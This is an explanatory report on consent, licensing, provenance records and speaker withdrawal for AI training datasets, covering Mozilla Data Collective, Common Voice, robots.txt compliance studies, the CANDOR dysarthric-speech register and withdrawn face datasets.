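The provider terms set stricter requirements for the data submitted. Providers must confirm that they have all legally required consents for personal data. They also need Mozilla's written approval for any data that "could reasonably be used to create biometric identifiers", which describes almost any clear recording of a voice. The request must set out the legal basis, the consents and the safeguards for the people affected. Approval covers only the dataset and use described in the request.

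According to SiliconANGLE, Mozilla says that it reviews every organisation and dataset before they join the platform. In its user terms, however, Mozilla does not promise this review and disclaims responsibility for a dataset's legality. Developers should therefore ask to see the blank consent form and not treat a listing as proof that speakers agreed.

Hosting is exclusive by default, though providers can opt out when they upload. Exclusivity makes it easier to keep a complete list of recipients, but a provider that had already released its corpus under CC0 could not make other websites take down their copies.

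At the platform's launch, founder E.M. Lewis-Jong acknowledged that mechanisms to enforce custom licence terms didn't yet exist, "but that is exactly what we're trying to build" (Axios, *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective*, 2025).

The launch announcement, Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025), lists watermarking, user-specific tagging and data poisoning among the platform's safeguards, but doesn't explain how they work or which datasets have them. Tagging normally means giving each downloader a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file can be traced to the account that downloaded it. That would help Mozilla find the student in the example above, but Mozilla would still have no contract with the company.

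### Approval, payment and custom licences

In May 2026 the collective became a separate British company. The September 2025 terms let Mozilla transfer its agreements with users freely, so Mozilla could pass those agreements to the new company without asking each downloader again.

At the same time, Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced an early version of "Request to Access". Uploaders can now require people to say who they are and why they want the data, and can refuse them access before they download anything. UGAkan's custodian could have used this to turn away anyone who wanted to build synthetic voices, but would still have depended on applicants to tell the truth and stick to their plans.

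Requiring approval is probably the most useful of the platform's controls, because a custodian can refuse access without a lawyer. But reviewing requests takes time, and the custodian of a popular corpus might receive hundreds a month. A student with a tight deadline may instead choose a dataset that is available immediately.

Mozilla described paid datasets as part of the platform at its launch in November 2025, but its provider terms that month stated that the platform didn't yet handle payments. In May 2026, Mozilla still listed payments as coming soon. Under the planned system, the buyer of a $1,000 dataset would pay $1,050, of which the uploader would receive $1,000 and the platform would keep $50. The provider terms don't require the uploader to share the money with the speakers.

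Custom licences are already in use. In April 2026 the Mozilla Data Collective catalogue listed Common Voice under CC0, a Saraiki speech synthesis dataset under a non-commercial share-alike licence and a Bamun one under NOODL. Datasets downloaded through the same account can come with different permissions, so developers need to keep the licence with each one.

### Instructions to web crawlers

Web publishers often want anyone to read their pages without an account, but don't want AI companies to train on them. Their oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file on a website that lists the pages that automated crawlers should avoid. A publisher can set rules for particular crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a formal specification in 2022 stating that the rules do not control access.

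A crawler can ignore robots.txt because it never has to accept any terms. In December 2025, New York federal judge Sidney Stein dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had illegally bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring the file. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

The instruction has more force in the EU, where a machine-readable objection can remove the copyright exception that AI companies rely on. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also commits companies that sign its copyright chapter to follow robots.txt.

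Newer systems let publishers say more than yes or no:

- Really Simple Licensing, introduced in September 2025, adds a link in robots.txt to a file of licence terms. A publisher can ask for credit, a fee for each crawl or a fee each time a model uses the content in an answer.
- The IETF's AI Preferences group has been drafting a common vocabulary, so that a publisher could allow search but refuse AI training. The preference could appear in robots.txt or accompany each page as the server sends it. Enforcement is outside the group's remit.

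Like Mozilla's terms, these systems are weaker once a copy moves elsewhere. A newspaper might block GPTBot but allow Common Crawl, whose archive OpenAI can download without visiting the newspaper's site. Narrators and podcasters whose work is on YouTube face a further problem because they can't edit YouTube's robots.txt.

Visual artists have similar trouble. Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt. But many of them didn't know about the file or couldn't edit it on the service that hosted their work.

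### How often crawlers obey

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues tested whether bots complied with robots.txt on their university's websites. They changed the file's instructions in stages and used server logs to track 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply as the instructions became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

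This is good evidence that a publisher can't rely on robots.txt, because the researchers controlled the instructions and could observe how crawlers responded. But the study covers only one institution, and its results for named bots exclude crawlers that pretend to be ordinary browsers. Most university pages are also less valuable to AI companies than a newspaper archive.

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. This figure is a poor estimate of how much forbidden text ends up in training data, because TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, its customers aren't a random sample of the web, and many of the requests come from assistants fetching a page to answer a user's question. Some companies argue that robots.txt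 was never meant to cover such requests.

Publishers can instead block crawlers at the network level, often through a company such as Cloudflare. This works against any bot the system can recognise, even one that ignores the publisher's instructions. It resembles Mozilla's approval step more than its licence terms, because it prevents the crawler from getting a copy.

### Paid content deals

Large publishers can sign contracts with developers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts.

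Such deals work much like the LDC's agreements, with a known recipient and negotiated uses. But the full contracts are rarely public, so an outsider can't check whether a deal covers future models or requires deletion when it ends. The people who wrote the content usually don't sign these deals. Reddit's users, for example, accepted its terms of service, and a journalist's employer may own the articles.

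In its 2025 lawsuit accusing Anthropic of scraping its website without a licence, Reddit described a system that automatically notifies licensed partners when a user removes a post. A speech custodian with a list of approved downloaders could do the same for withdrawn recordings, but the notice wouldn't reach the company that used the student's copy.

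## Keeping a provenance record

A company that gets one of Reddit's deletion notices can act on it only if it can find the post in its training data. To do that, it needs a provenance record, which shows where each item came from, what permission covers it, and who has handled it. Dataset builders often record at least the rough origin of their data, but they record permission much less often. Both kinds of information tend to get lost when someone merges datasets.

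### What a speech datasheet asks

Datasheets for datasets follow a practice from the electronics industry, where manufacturers document each component. In 2023, researchers at Sony AI and Cornell University added questions for speech in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, after reviewing 220 speech datasets. Several of the questions concern provenance:

- Did the builders record people themselves, or download existing audio? If they downloaded it, what permission did they have?
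- Did speakers agree to the release of accompanying details, such as a disability?
- Did the builders remove personal information from the transcripts, the audio or both?
- How much speech did they collect but leave out, and why?
- Can users see other documents, such as the agreements that speakers signed?

The question about removing information matters because builders often delete a name from the transcript but leave it audible in the recording. The signed agreements are the most useful item for anyone tracing permission. A developer who could compare UGAkan's consent form with its licence would have seen at once that the form permitted less than the licence.

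A datasheet normally has one answer per question for the whole dataset. If 900 speakers accepted one consent form and 100 accepted a later, stricter one, a single "yes" to the consent question hides the difference. Dataset builders also answer in their own words, so comparing a hundred datasheets takes a lot of reading.

### What builders leave out

In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) read the documentation for 114 datasets that contain human voices. They drew up 143 questions, such as whether the documentation mentions that speakers consented. They answered "yes" if it only stated this, and "yes with evidence" if it also included evidence, such as the message that speakers received. A "no" meant only that the documentation didn't mention the subject, so a builder who had asked every speaker for consent but never wrote about it would have got a "no".

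For their main analysis, Hutiri and colleagues grouped the questions into categories and marked generously. A dataset passed on consent if its documentation gave a positive answer to any one of nine consent questions. Even so, ownership and licensing was the only ethical category that more than half of the datasets passed, and naming a licence was enough to pass it. Builders who scraped their data or reused earlier datasets hardly ever mentioned consent or privacy in their documentation. Very few builders of any kind described how they would remove a record, number new versions or retire the dataset.

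Builders who recruited speakers or took donations documented their datasets better than those who scraped, but scraping was the main method of collection for datasets above 1,000 hours. Documentation therefore tends to be worst for the largest datasets. Hutiri and colleagues chose mainly well-cited datasets, and obscure ones may well be documented even less thoroughly.

### Tracing a dataset back to its sources

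The audit by Longpre and colleagues covered 3,916 text, speech and video datasets from 659 organisations. The text datasets contained 2.1 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. AI researchers manually traced each dataset through code repositories, websites and papers to its original sources. They also manually recorded the dataset's own licence and the terms on each source, including those of any AI model that had generated part of the data.

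The table gives their results. All shares are of tokens or hours except in the last row, which counts datasets.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Dataset licence is non-commercial | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| At least one source has a non-commercial restriction | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Licence is permissive or missing, but a source is restricted | 79% | 55% | 65% |
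| Datasets with no documented licence | 19% | 14% | 36% |

The audit's 99.8% figure for text covers data used in the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions. AI models generated a lot of that text. OpenAI and some other providers forbid customers to use a model's output to build a competing model, and Longpre and colleagues counted that as a restriction on the source. Like other contracts, those terms may not bind someone who only downloads the text, and Longpre and colleagues left open whether they are enforceable.

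Builders of synthetic text datasets also kept poor records of which model generated the text. The most common entry, for 15% of synthetic datasets, was ChatGPT with no version given. Without a version or a date, it is hard to work out which of OpenAI's terms applied.

Missing records can also make data look more restricted than it is. Builders often merge text datasets into large collections without passing on the separate licences. Longpre and colleagues found a lot of text licensed for commercial use in such collections, with no clear way to separate it from the rest. A cautious developer would have to give up the whole collection or trace the licences again.

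### Merged corpora in 2026

Some researchers now admit these gaps openly. Kong (2026), in *Omni-JEV*, trained a model to decide when a voice assistant should listen, speak or stop. Kong merged nine families of sources into about 348,000 examples, two of which had problems:

- One set of conversations, FD v3, had no licence record of its own in Kong's archive. The previous version had an open-source licence, but Kong sensibly didn't assume that it covered both.
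- Kong had inherited an unpublished text corpus from earlier work and couldn't establish who owned the text. It supplied about one in seven examples.

Kong believes that translating, relabelling or synthesising speech from a source does not remove its licence or privacy conditions. Two non-commercial sources supplied about 64% of the examples, and Kong released neither the data nor the model. Kong kept a link from each example to its source, which helped to stop related recordings from appearing in both the training and test data. The same links would make it easy to remove FD v3 if its licence proved unsuitable.

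Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026) assembled the compilation of more than ten million entries used in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*. It combines transcripts from LibriSpeech and another audiobook corpus with Wikipedia articles, text messages and a set of negated sentences. They credit each source but leave licensing to the original terms, and they don't specify which copy of Wikipedia they used. A company that wanted to sell a product trained on the compilation would have to investigate five sources, one of which is made from other data.

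In *VoiceTextBlender*, Peng, Puvvada and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 85,000 hours of speech. They couldn't release part of the data for licence reasons, so they published statistics about that part instead. Statistics describe a corpus reasonably well, but a speaker can't use them to find a recording.

### What CANDOR's register contains

Muller and colleagues have a much better record for CANDOR, their collection of 61 speech corpora for research on dysarthria. They acquired the corpora under 24 types of licence, from CC0 to individually negotiated contracts. Their register has a row for each corpus, with fields for:

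- whether they have acquired it;
- the licence, with a link to its text;
- the evidence of permission, such as a signed PDF, an email thread or a public dataset page;
- the date of any signature;
- whether they may redistribute it or use it commercially;
- the countries it passed through on its way to them;
- the custodian, and the data controller responsible under privacy law.

A licence for the Spanish-language corpus PC-GITA was signed on 4 March 2026. The recordings went from Colombia to Mexico and then to the United Kingdom.

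The evidence field is probably the most valuable, because it shows whether permission rests on a signed contract or an informal favour. Seven corpora fall into the group that Muller and colleagues call legally weakest, which includes email permissions and informal sharing between colleagues. In two cases there was no agreement at all. Clips of French and German speakers with ALS, a form of motor neurone disease, came from broadcast documentaries, and neither the broadcasters nor the speakers had given permission. Muller and colleagues don't redistribute the clips, but they still use them to test models and make synthetic speech. The register makes this use easy to see but no more acceptable.

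The register documents consent by corpus, not by speaker. For most corpora it names the custodian and the agreement but omits the protocol under which speakers consented. Muller and colleagues rely on the custodian's own ethics approval. They acknowledge that approval for the original study doesn't automatically cover merging the recordings into a new corpus or releasing models trained on them. If 95 speakers in a corpus agreed to sharing and five refused, but the custodian mistakenly sent all 100, no one could detect the mistake from the register alone.

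A register also needs maintenance. When Muller and colleagues added up the rows, they found three out-of-date subtotals, because someone had added corpora without recalculating. For two corpora in Ga, a Ghanaian language, the register gave the length of one file as the length of the whole corpus. Muller and colleagues now recommend that software recalculate totals after every change. They also found shared recordings in three corpora besides UGAkan, and only the custodians of those three can say whether the speaker codes belong to the same person.

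#### When the record identifies someone

Four rows in the register describe a corpus with only one speaker. Someone with the hospital's patient list might be able to identify that speaker by combining the country, medical condition, hospital and date of the agreement.

Muller and colleagues tested how easily software could identify three of these speakers by voice. When it compared each speaker with about 2,300 people, 82% of its matches were right for one speaker, but most were wrong for the other two. When it compared a speaker with only one candidate, it was almost always right. Muller and colleagues therefore plan to publish most of the register but keep the custodian, country and dates for these four rows under the same controls as the audio. A lab with similar entries would also need public and restricted versions of its register.

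### How much of CANDOR is open

Of the 61 corpora, 31 contain dysarthric speech and the others contain healthy speech for comparison. The table shows how much of the dysarthric speech has an open licence, which lets anyone reuse and redistribute the recordings, including commercially.

| | Corpora | Speakers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 corpora | 29.0% | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Without the Speech Accessibility Project | 30.0% | 26.2% | 31.2% |

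Most of the difference between the rows comes from the Speech Accessibility Project, which has more than half of the speakers and about three-quarters of the hours. Without it, open licences cover about the same share of hours as of corpora, so CANDOR is weak evidence that open medical corpora are generally small. It is still good evidence that a count of datasets can mislead, since a lab could truthfully report that 29% of its datasets were open even if those datasets supplied only 8% of its audio.

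The choice of corpora to count matters just as much. If Muller and colleagues had included the healthy speech, 61% of the corpora would have been open, because much of that speech comes from open collections such as LibriSpeech and Common Voice.

Even 10.5% is generous, because it counts UGAkan as open despite its consent form. Without UGAkan's 38 speakers, the share would be 8.6%.

Nineteen of the 31 corpora can't be redistributed, so Muller and colleagues can't offer CANDOR as a single download. A researcher who wants the restricted audio must apply to each custodian.

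### Which terms derived data inherit

Muller and colleagues apply different rules to three kinds of output.

| Output | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Content-bearing data | Recordings, and copies with a different voice | Follow the strictest term of any source on each dimension |
| Trained parameters | A speech recognition model | Release if the source agreements allow it and the model doesn't reproduce recordings |
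| Aggregate measures | Averages, summary tables and analysis code | Publish freely |

The five dimensions for content-bearing data are redistribution, commercial use, derivative works, lasting storage and how long the recipient may keep the data. Suppose a university makes synthetic clips using voices from corpus A and sentences from corpus B. Corpus A has a Creative Commons non-commercial licence. Corpus B's data use agreement, a contract that limits what the recipient may do, bars cloud storage. The other terms in the table are invented to complete the example.

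| Dimension | Corpus A | Corpus B | Synthetic clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Non-commercial only | Yes | Non-commercial only |
| Commercial use | No | Yes | No |
| Derivative works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting storage | Anywhere | Not in the cloud | Not in the cloud |
| Time limit | None | Five years | Five years |

The university can't sell the clips or keep them on a cloud drive, because each corpus imposes one of those limits. If it had merely stored the two sets of recordings in one folder, it could separate them and go back to A's terms for A's recordings. But it can't separate the voice from the sentence in a finished clip, so it needs to check both corpora's terms before making any clips.

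Muller and colleagues apply the storage limit only to lasting copies. They send recordings to rented computers for training and delete the copies afterwards. A custodian that banned cloud storage might not accept that distinction, so asking before uploading anything would be safer.

The rule's main advantage is that software can apply it, and Muller and colleagues plan to publish a calculator that does. They present the rule as their own policy, not as an interpretation of the law, and it is stricter than some of their sources require.

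The rule also has gaps. None of the five dimensions covers what the data is used for. UGAkan's consent form limits the recordings to training speech recognition, but a project to clone the speakers' voices could pass all five checks. Choosing the strictest term works better for bans than for duties, because if two sources each require credit, the builder must credit both. The rule also can't settle a conflict between two share-alike licences, because neither is stricter than the other.

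#### Synthetic speech

CANDOR has 20 pools of derived or synthetic speech for training, and the dysarthric part alone comes to 944 hours. Muller and colleagues made them in three ways:

- Voice conversion replaced the speaker's voice with a healthy person's but kept the words, timing and pronunciation. They treat the result like the original recording. Otherwise anyone could remove a restriction by changing the voice.
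- Speech generators trained on dysarthric speech read new sentences in healthy people's voices. These clips contain no original recording, but they depend on the terms for the training data, the donor's voice and sometimes the text.
- Other generators read existing transcripts in healthy voices. The clips inherit only the words, but restrictions on the transcripts still prevent redistribution.

Of the 20 pools, 18 can't be redistributed. A record that listed only one source for each clip would omit many of the reasons. Each clip's record needs separate fields for the original recording, the voice, the text and the data used to train the generator.

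### The Portuguese voices

Muller and colleagues broke their own rule when they made synthetic Portuguese speech. They had very little real dysarthric speech in Portuguese, so they trained a generator on dysarthric speech from another corpus whose agreement allowed it. They then used the generator to copy the voices of 367 Portuguese speakers. Of these, 347 came from AVFAD, a University of Aveiro corpus whose Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use and the sharing of altered versions.

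This kind of licence, often called "no-derivatives", does let people adapt the material for non-commercial purposes, as long as they don't share the result. Muller and colleagues' policy is stricter and forbids adapting it at all. They reason that data which can never be shared is a lasting liability, and that a builder should read the licence before paying for the computing.

Their software checked the other four dimensions but not derivative works. AVFAD also supplied the voices, though not the dysarthric speech, and the check missed that route, so the pool passed.

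Muller and colleagues say they broke no term of AVFAD's licence, because they have never shared the pool and have barred its commercial use. They assume that copying a voice counts as adapting the recording it came from. The Lovo case suggests that US copyright law might not treat it that way. But someone building a dataset today needs a policy they can apply before courts settle such questions.

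They have since added derivative works to the check, but they kept the pool. Their Portuguese recognition model was trained on 18,273 clips, of which only 34 were real speech, so removing the synthetic clips would have left almost no training data. They still report the model's results and explain where the data came from. The new check should prevent the same mistake, but they haven't applied their rule to the existing pool, which violates it.

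They recommend publishing the list of dimensions so that other people can spot a missing one. The software could also block any source with a licence term it doesn't recognise until someone has read the licence. This check would have blocked AVFAD because of its "no-derivatives" label, even though nobody had written a rule for that term.

### When a model counts as data

Most of CANDOR's source agreements don't cover what happens to derived data or models, but the Speech Accessibility Project's does. As Muller and colleagues describe it, a model trained on the recordings counts as "Results", not "Data", if it contains no more than a minimal portion of the recordings. The project encourages recipients to make their Results public, and recipients keep the right to use them commercially after the agreement ends.

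The clause settles a question that Creative Commons licences leave open. A company can keep a recogniser it has trained after its access to the recordings expires, provided the model contains only a minimal portion of them. This is hard to show, and a model that has memorised recordings and can reproduce them might not qualify. Muller and colleagues therefore require a test for memorisation before they release any model, but they haven't reported such a test or released a model yet.

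Other custodians are stricter. One agreement allows only scientific research and the evaluation of methods. Another extends its ban to "any derived data", which Muller and colleagues consider broad enough to cover a trained model. They leave such corpora out of any model they release unless the custodian gives written permission.

A model's record should also name the model it started from. Muller and colleagues trained six recognition models from an earlier one that had learned from 1,027,832 clips. Only 278 of these clips (0.03%) came from three sets of recordings that they later excluded from CANDOR, but excluding the recordings did not change the six models. The researchers could report the exact number of excluded clips because they knew what the earlier model had learned from.

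### Records for trillions of tokens

CANDOR has 61 sources, and a frontier lab may have millions. The largest body of text is the pretraining set, from which a language model first learns. If it has 10 trillion tokens, in documents of 1,000 tokens each, it contains 10 billion documents. A provenance record with a 500-byte entry for each document would take up 5 terabytes, about an eighth of the space needed for the text itself at four bytes per token.

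Recording the origin of every document is therefore practical for a lab. Hugging Face did something similar for FineWeb, a public dataset of about 15 trillion tokens of web text that it released in 2024. Each document comes with its web address, the date of the crawl and the file it came from.

Permission is harder because someone has to find and interpret the terms. Spending one minute on each of the 10 billion documents would take about 83,000 years of full-time work. If they came from 20 million websites, spending one minute on each website would take 167 years. A large lab could pay for that, but a minute is too short to read most websites' terms.

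Starting with the websites that supply the most text would be more practical. Five people could review the largest 10,000 in a year, spending an hour on each. Software could collect robots.txt files and licence tags from the rest, and a language model could read the terms, with people checking a sample. Longpre and colleagues covered trillions of tokens by hand because they traced datasets rather than individual pages. But those datasets had named builders and usually some documentation, which many web pages lack.

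No single level of detail is enough. A sensible division would be:

| Level | What to record | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Item, such as a web page or audio clip | A code, a fingerprint of the content, its address, the collection date, its source and any items it was made from | Software, at collection |
| Source, such as a website or corpus | The licence or terms, their date, the evidence of permission and any limits on use | People for the largest sources, software for the rest |
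| Batch, meaning a set of items prepared together for training | The items included, the filters applied, the date of the last permission check and the training runs that used it | Software, at each run |

If a lab recorded only batches, it might know that it used a Common Crawl archive from March, but not whether it kept a particular author's page. A lab that recorded only sources would know a website's terms, but not which of the site's pages passed the filters. The item code connects the levels, so the lab needs to store the terms only once for each source. When the terms change, the lab should add a dated version and keep the old one, because earlier training runs relied on it.

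Some permissions have to be recorded with each item. Uploaders to YouTube and the Internet Archive choose a licence for each file, so one entry for the whole website would be wrong. Users can change their chat settings at any time, and recruited speakers may give different answers on the same form. The lab can have software copy the licence tag, setting or answer when it collects the item, with very little effort. Recovering that information years later could be impossible.

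The item code also has to stay attached to the data through every processing step. Before training, labs typically cut documents into pieces, join short ones together and shuffle the result. If the lab doesn't save a list of which documents went into each piece, even a perfect record of its web crawl won't show what the model was trained on. Speech developers face the same problem when they cut an hour of audio into hundreds of clips. Speaker codes also need the name of the corpus in front, because two corpora can both have a "speaker 12".

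Removing duplicates can also make the record misleading. Suppose the same article appears on a newspaper's website, which forbids AI training, and on a blog with a Creative Commons tag. Software that removes duplicates might keep the blog's copy and delete the newspaper's, along with its address. The record would show a permissive licence for an article that the newspaper had tried to keep out of training data. The lab should keep the address of every copy it found and follow the strictest terms among them until someone works out who owns the article.

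## Removing a speaker from a dataset and its copies

Keeping track of every copy in a dataset also helps when a speaker withdraws, because the custodian can see which files to delete. But the custodian can't delete files from other people's computers. It has to find out who has a copy of the dataset, ask them to delete the speaker's clips and trust them to do it.

### A request to Common Voice

Suppose a volunteer who has recorded 300 clips for Common Voice wants to withdraw them. Mozilla has to:

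1. confirm which account belongs to the volunteer;
2. find the clips recorded through that account;
3. leave them out of the next release;
4. tell people who downloaded earlier releases.

The first step can fail if a volunteer deletes their account before asking Mozilla to delete their recordings, because Mozilla then has no way to link the recordings to them. Mozilla explains on a help page that volunteers can delete their accounts themselves but must use a contact form to have their recordings deleted, so anyone who wants both should send the form first. If a volunteer deletes only the account, Mozilla keeps the recordings without the account details.

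Many people who want to leave would delete their account first, so this mistake is easy to make. Mozilla could prevent it by asking people, before it deletes their account, what should happen to their recordings.

Mozilla also warns that "it may not be possible to honor all deletion requests" because of "data integrity issues", which it doesn't explain. The issues might be technical, such as a broken link between an account and its clips, or Mozilla might be reluctant to change data that researchers rely on. The reason matters for European volunteers because the GDPR makes exceptions for unidentifiable data and research, but not for mere inconvenience.

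Mozilla can find a speaker's clips by using the speaker codes in its releases. A sample entry on Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for common_voice* has a 128-character code in place of a name, along with the speaker's age group, sex and accent. Volunteers who record without an account need a way other than logging in to show which clips are theirs.

Even a new login system can break the connection between speakers and their recordings. When Mozilla changed Common Voice's logins, it linked the new accounts to people's past contributions, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *common voice accounts are changing*. Without that link, existing volunteers would have been in the same position as people who had deleted their accounts.

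Mozilla removes clips from releases only when a volunteer asks, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Even clips that reviewers have rejected stay in the releases.

The volunteer may have to wait until the next release for their clips to be removed. Common Voice publishes a release every three months and fixes its contents beforehand. For version 24.0, Common Voice (2025) set a cut-off of 5 December for new recordings and planned to publish on 17 December, but didn't mention a cut-off for deletions. The following English release has 9 March 2026 in its file name, but Common Voice published it on 30 March. A volunteer who asked for deletion on 10 March might have missed that release, and their clips would then have stayed in the newest release until about June.

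That is slow by the standards of the GDPR, which requires erasure "without undue delay" and normally gives a controller a month to tell the person what it has done. Mozilla could accept deletions until the day of publication or rebuild the current release, though rebuilding the English release would mean replacing an 88 GB download.

### Anonymous clips are harder to withdraw

Speaker codes hide volunteers' names from downloaders, but they also make it hard for volunteers to find their own clips. In the forum thread *How can i have my own voices?*, a volunteer asked how to download only their own recordings. Someone replied that this wasn't possible from a public release because Mozilla had promised not to publish recordings alongside usernames. Volunteers in Europe could ask Mozilla for their data under the GDPR. The volunteer then thought of downloading the whole dataset and looking for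 the code whose clip count matched their own.

That would probably work for someone with an unusual total. A stranger could also do it, because Common Voice has a leaderboard of how many recordings volunteers have made, for those who choose to appear publicly. Mozilla forbids downloaders from identifying speakers, but it can't easily detect someone comparing the leaderboard with the dataset.

After a volunteer deletes their account, Mozilla may therefore be unable to find their clips, even though a friend could still recognise the voice.

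A custodian could avoid this by giving each speaker a random withdrawal code when they record:

1. The custodian shows the code to the speaker, who keeps it.
2. It stores only a hash of the code with the clips. A hash is a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original.
3. It deletes the speaker's name and email address once it no longer needs them.
4. If someone later submits the code, the custodian hashes it again and deletes the clips with the same hash.

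If speakers can withdraw by using a code, the custodian doesn't need to know who they are. Some people will lose their codes, and a thief could use a stolen code to delete someone's clips. The custodian may also have to keep signed forms in a separate, restricted file as proof of consent. But speakers could withdraw even if they had deleted their account or never had one.

### Telling people who have a copy

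Common Voice used to email each downloader a link instead of offering a direct download. The team explained in *Voice Corpus*, a draft community guide, that it wanted "a way to contact everyone who downloaded the data" if contributors asked for deletion.

Mozilla seems to have used those addresses. A thread on its forum, last active on 5 April 2024, is titled "Regarding the email on Deletion Request". The title suggests that at least one person had received an email about a deletion request, but it doesn't show how many people did or whether they deleted anything.

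There is better evidence that some withdrawals reached a second dataset. MOCKS, a test set for software that listens for a keyword chosen by the user, takes some of its speech from Common Voice. In *MCV_train_list_update*, m-wosik deleted entries for clips that speakers had asked Common Voice to remove, and another contributor accepted the change. The speakers had probably never heard of MOCKS. This worked because someone still maintained the dataset, which isn't true of many research datasets a few years after publication. Anyone who had already downloaded MOCKS would also need to hear about the update.

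A good notice would list the file names of the withdrawn clips, because recipients can't search for a speaker whose name they never had. It would also list the releases that contain the clips and include a deadline and a request for a reply.

Recipients can't rely on updates to remove withdrawn clips. Mozilla has also offered "delta" releases, which contain only the clips added since the previous release. Someone who updates a copy by adding each delta would keep clips that were later withdrawn.

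Withdrawal notices reduce privacy because they show which recordings someone wanted to take back, though a downloader could get much the same list by comparing two releases. Sending one notice every three months, with all the withdrawn clips mixed together, would at least make it harder to pick out one person.

Mozilla now distributes Common Voice through Mozilla Data Collective, whose *Terms of Service* (2025) require account holders to keep their contact details current. This should give Mozilla a better mailing list. The terms also require downloaders to follow data protection law, so a European company that ignored a notice could be breaking both the law and its contract.

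Mozilla's terms don't require people who download a corpus to delete a withdrawn speaker's clips. Mozilla could add that requirement, since it reserves the right to change the terms and treats continued use of the platform as acceptance. But the change wouldn't bind someone who downloaded a corpus once and never used the platform again.

### Old releases on other websites

Mozilla has emptied its own Common Voice pages on Hugging Face, but other users' copies have stayed online. *Dataset Card for Common Voice Corpus 17.0*, which describes an "unofficial version" of a 2024 release, was still up in May 2026. Its preview had stopped working because Hugging Face no longer supports the script behind it, but a broken preview doesn't delete any audio.

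Other copies were online before Mozilla changed its distribution in October 2025. *common_voice_17_0*, uploaded by the company Fixie.ai, had 2.93 million rows for English alone. fsicoli's *common_voice_19_0* shared a later release as a set of audio archives. A speaker who withdraws from Common Voice would have to find each copy separately.

One listing, *common voice 17 0*, contains only Mozilla's notice about the move. Its owner may have removed the data, or someone may have duplicated Mozilla's page after Mozilla emptied it.

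People and programs also keep trying to download old releases. The Mozilla Foundation's emptied page for release 13 still recorded 2,066 downloads in a month, probably because old software requests the dataset automatically. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, lists the December 2020 release as the default in its catalogue. A developer who finds a working copy of that release would get the recordings of everyone in it who has since withdrawn.

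Mozilla has struggled to retire its own old releases. It once replaced direct downloads of them with email requests, but brought direct downloads back because the new process wasn't working well (Common Voice's *Need an old version of the dataset?*). Researchers need old releases to repeat experiments exactly. A custodian could delete withdrawn clips from the old releases too and publish the number removed. Losing 300 clips out of 2.93 million would hardly change an average result.

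### The withdrawn face datasets

Taking a whole dataset offline doesn't necessarily work better than removing one person from it. In April 2019, two well-known image datasets disappeared from their official websites after critics objected to how researchers had collected and used them. They were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, and DukeMTMC, surveillance video of people at Duke University.

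Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets, a third face dataset or anything derived from them. In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives in papers from 2020, and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. Some of those projects may have started before the withdrawals, since research takes time to publish.

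But the images were still available. Peng and colleagues found the original MS-Celeb-1M on two archive sites, along with 20 code repositories with models trained on it and five derived datasets that contained its images. They couldn't find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still included its images.

MS-Celeb-1M's licence banned redistribution. Microsoft took down the licence along with the website, so people who found a copy elsewhere could no longer check the official terms. Neither MS-Celeb-1M's creators nor DukeMTMC's clearly told people to stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research ethics rules, but not through official channels, and the dataset's web address returned only an error.

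A custodian can avoid that confusion with little effort by keeping a page at the dataset's old web address. The page should give the reason for the withdrawal, the terms that still apply and what people with copies should do. Journals and conferences could then ask researchers to check that page before publishing, as some do for retracted papers.

Later evidence is patchier. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reported that people were still using MS-Celeb-1M to build new datasets. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using it in December 2022, and contrasted this with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. The two counts aren't comparable, because Peng and colleagues counted repositories containing trained models, while the later researchers searched Google for the dataset's name. Neither count includes private copies.

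### Corpora with known recipients

Spotify controlled its podcast dataset much more tightly. It offered researchers about 228,000 episodes in English and Portuguese (roughly 126,000 hours) for non-commercial use. Its staff approved each request by hand, and recipients had to sign a data sharing agreement before they got a download link.

By December 2023 Spotify had ended access to its podcast dataset, citing shifting priorities. That stopped new downloads, but not the use of existing copies. Spotify sent its agreement to approved applicants instead of posting it with the dataset, so podcasters couldn't tell from the public page whether researchers would ever have to delete an episode. Spotify knew who had signed the agreement, so it could have written to all of them.

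When the Linguistic Data Consortium withdraws a corpus from its catalogue, organisations that already have the files need a separate instruction to delete them. Removing a single speaker from an old corpus is harder still. Someone who made calls for Switchboard in 1990 could withdraw them only if the custodian still had a list linking names to caller codes, or if the caller could identify the calls some other way.

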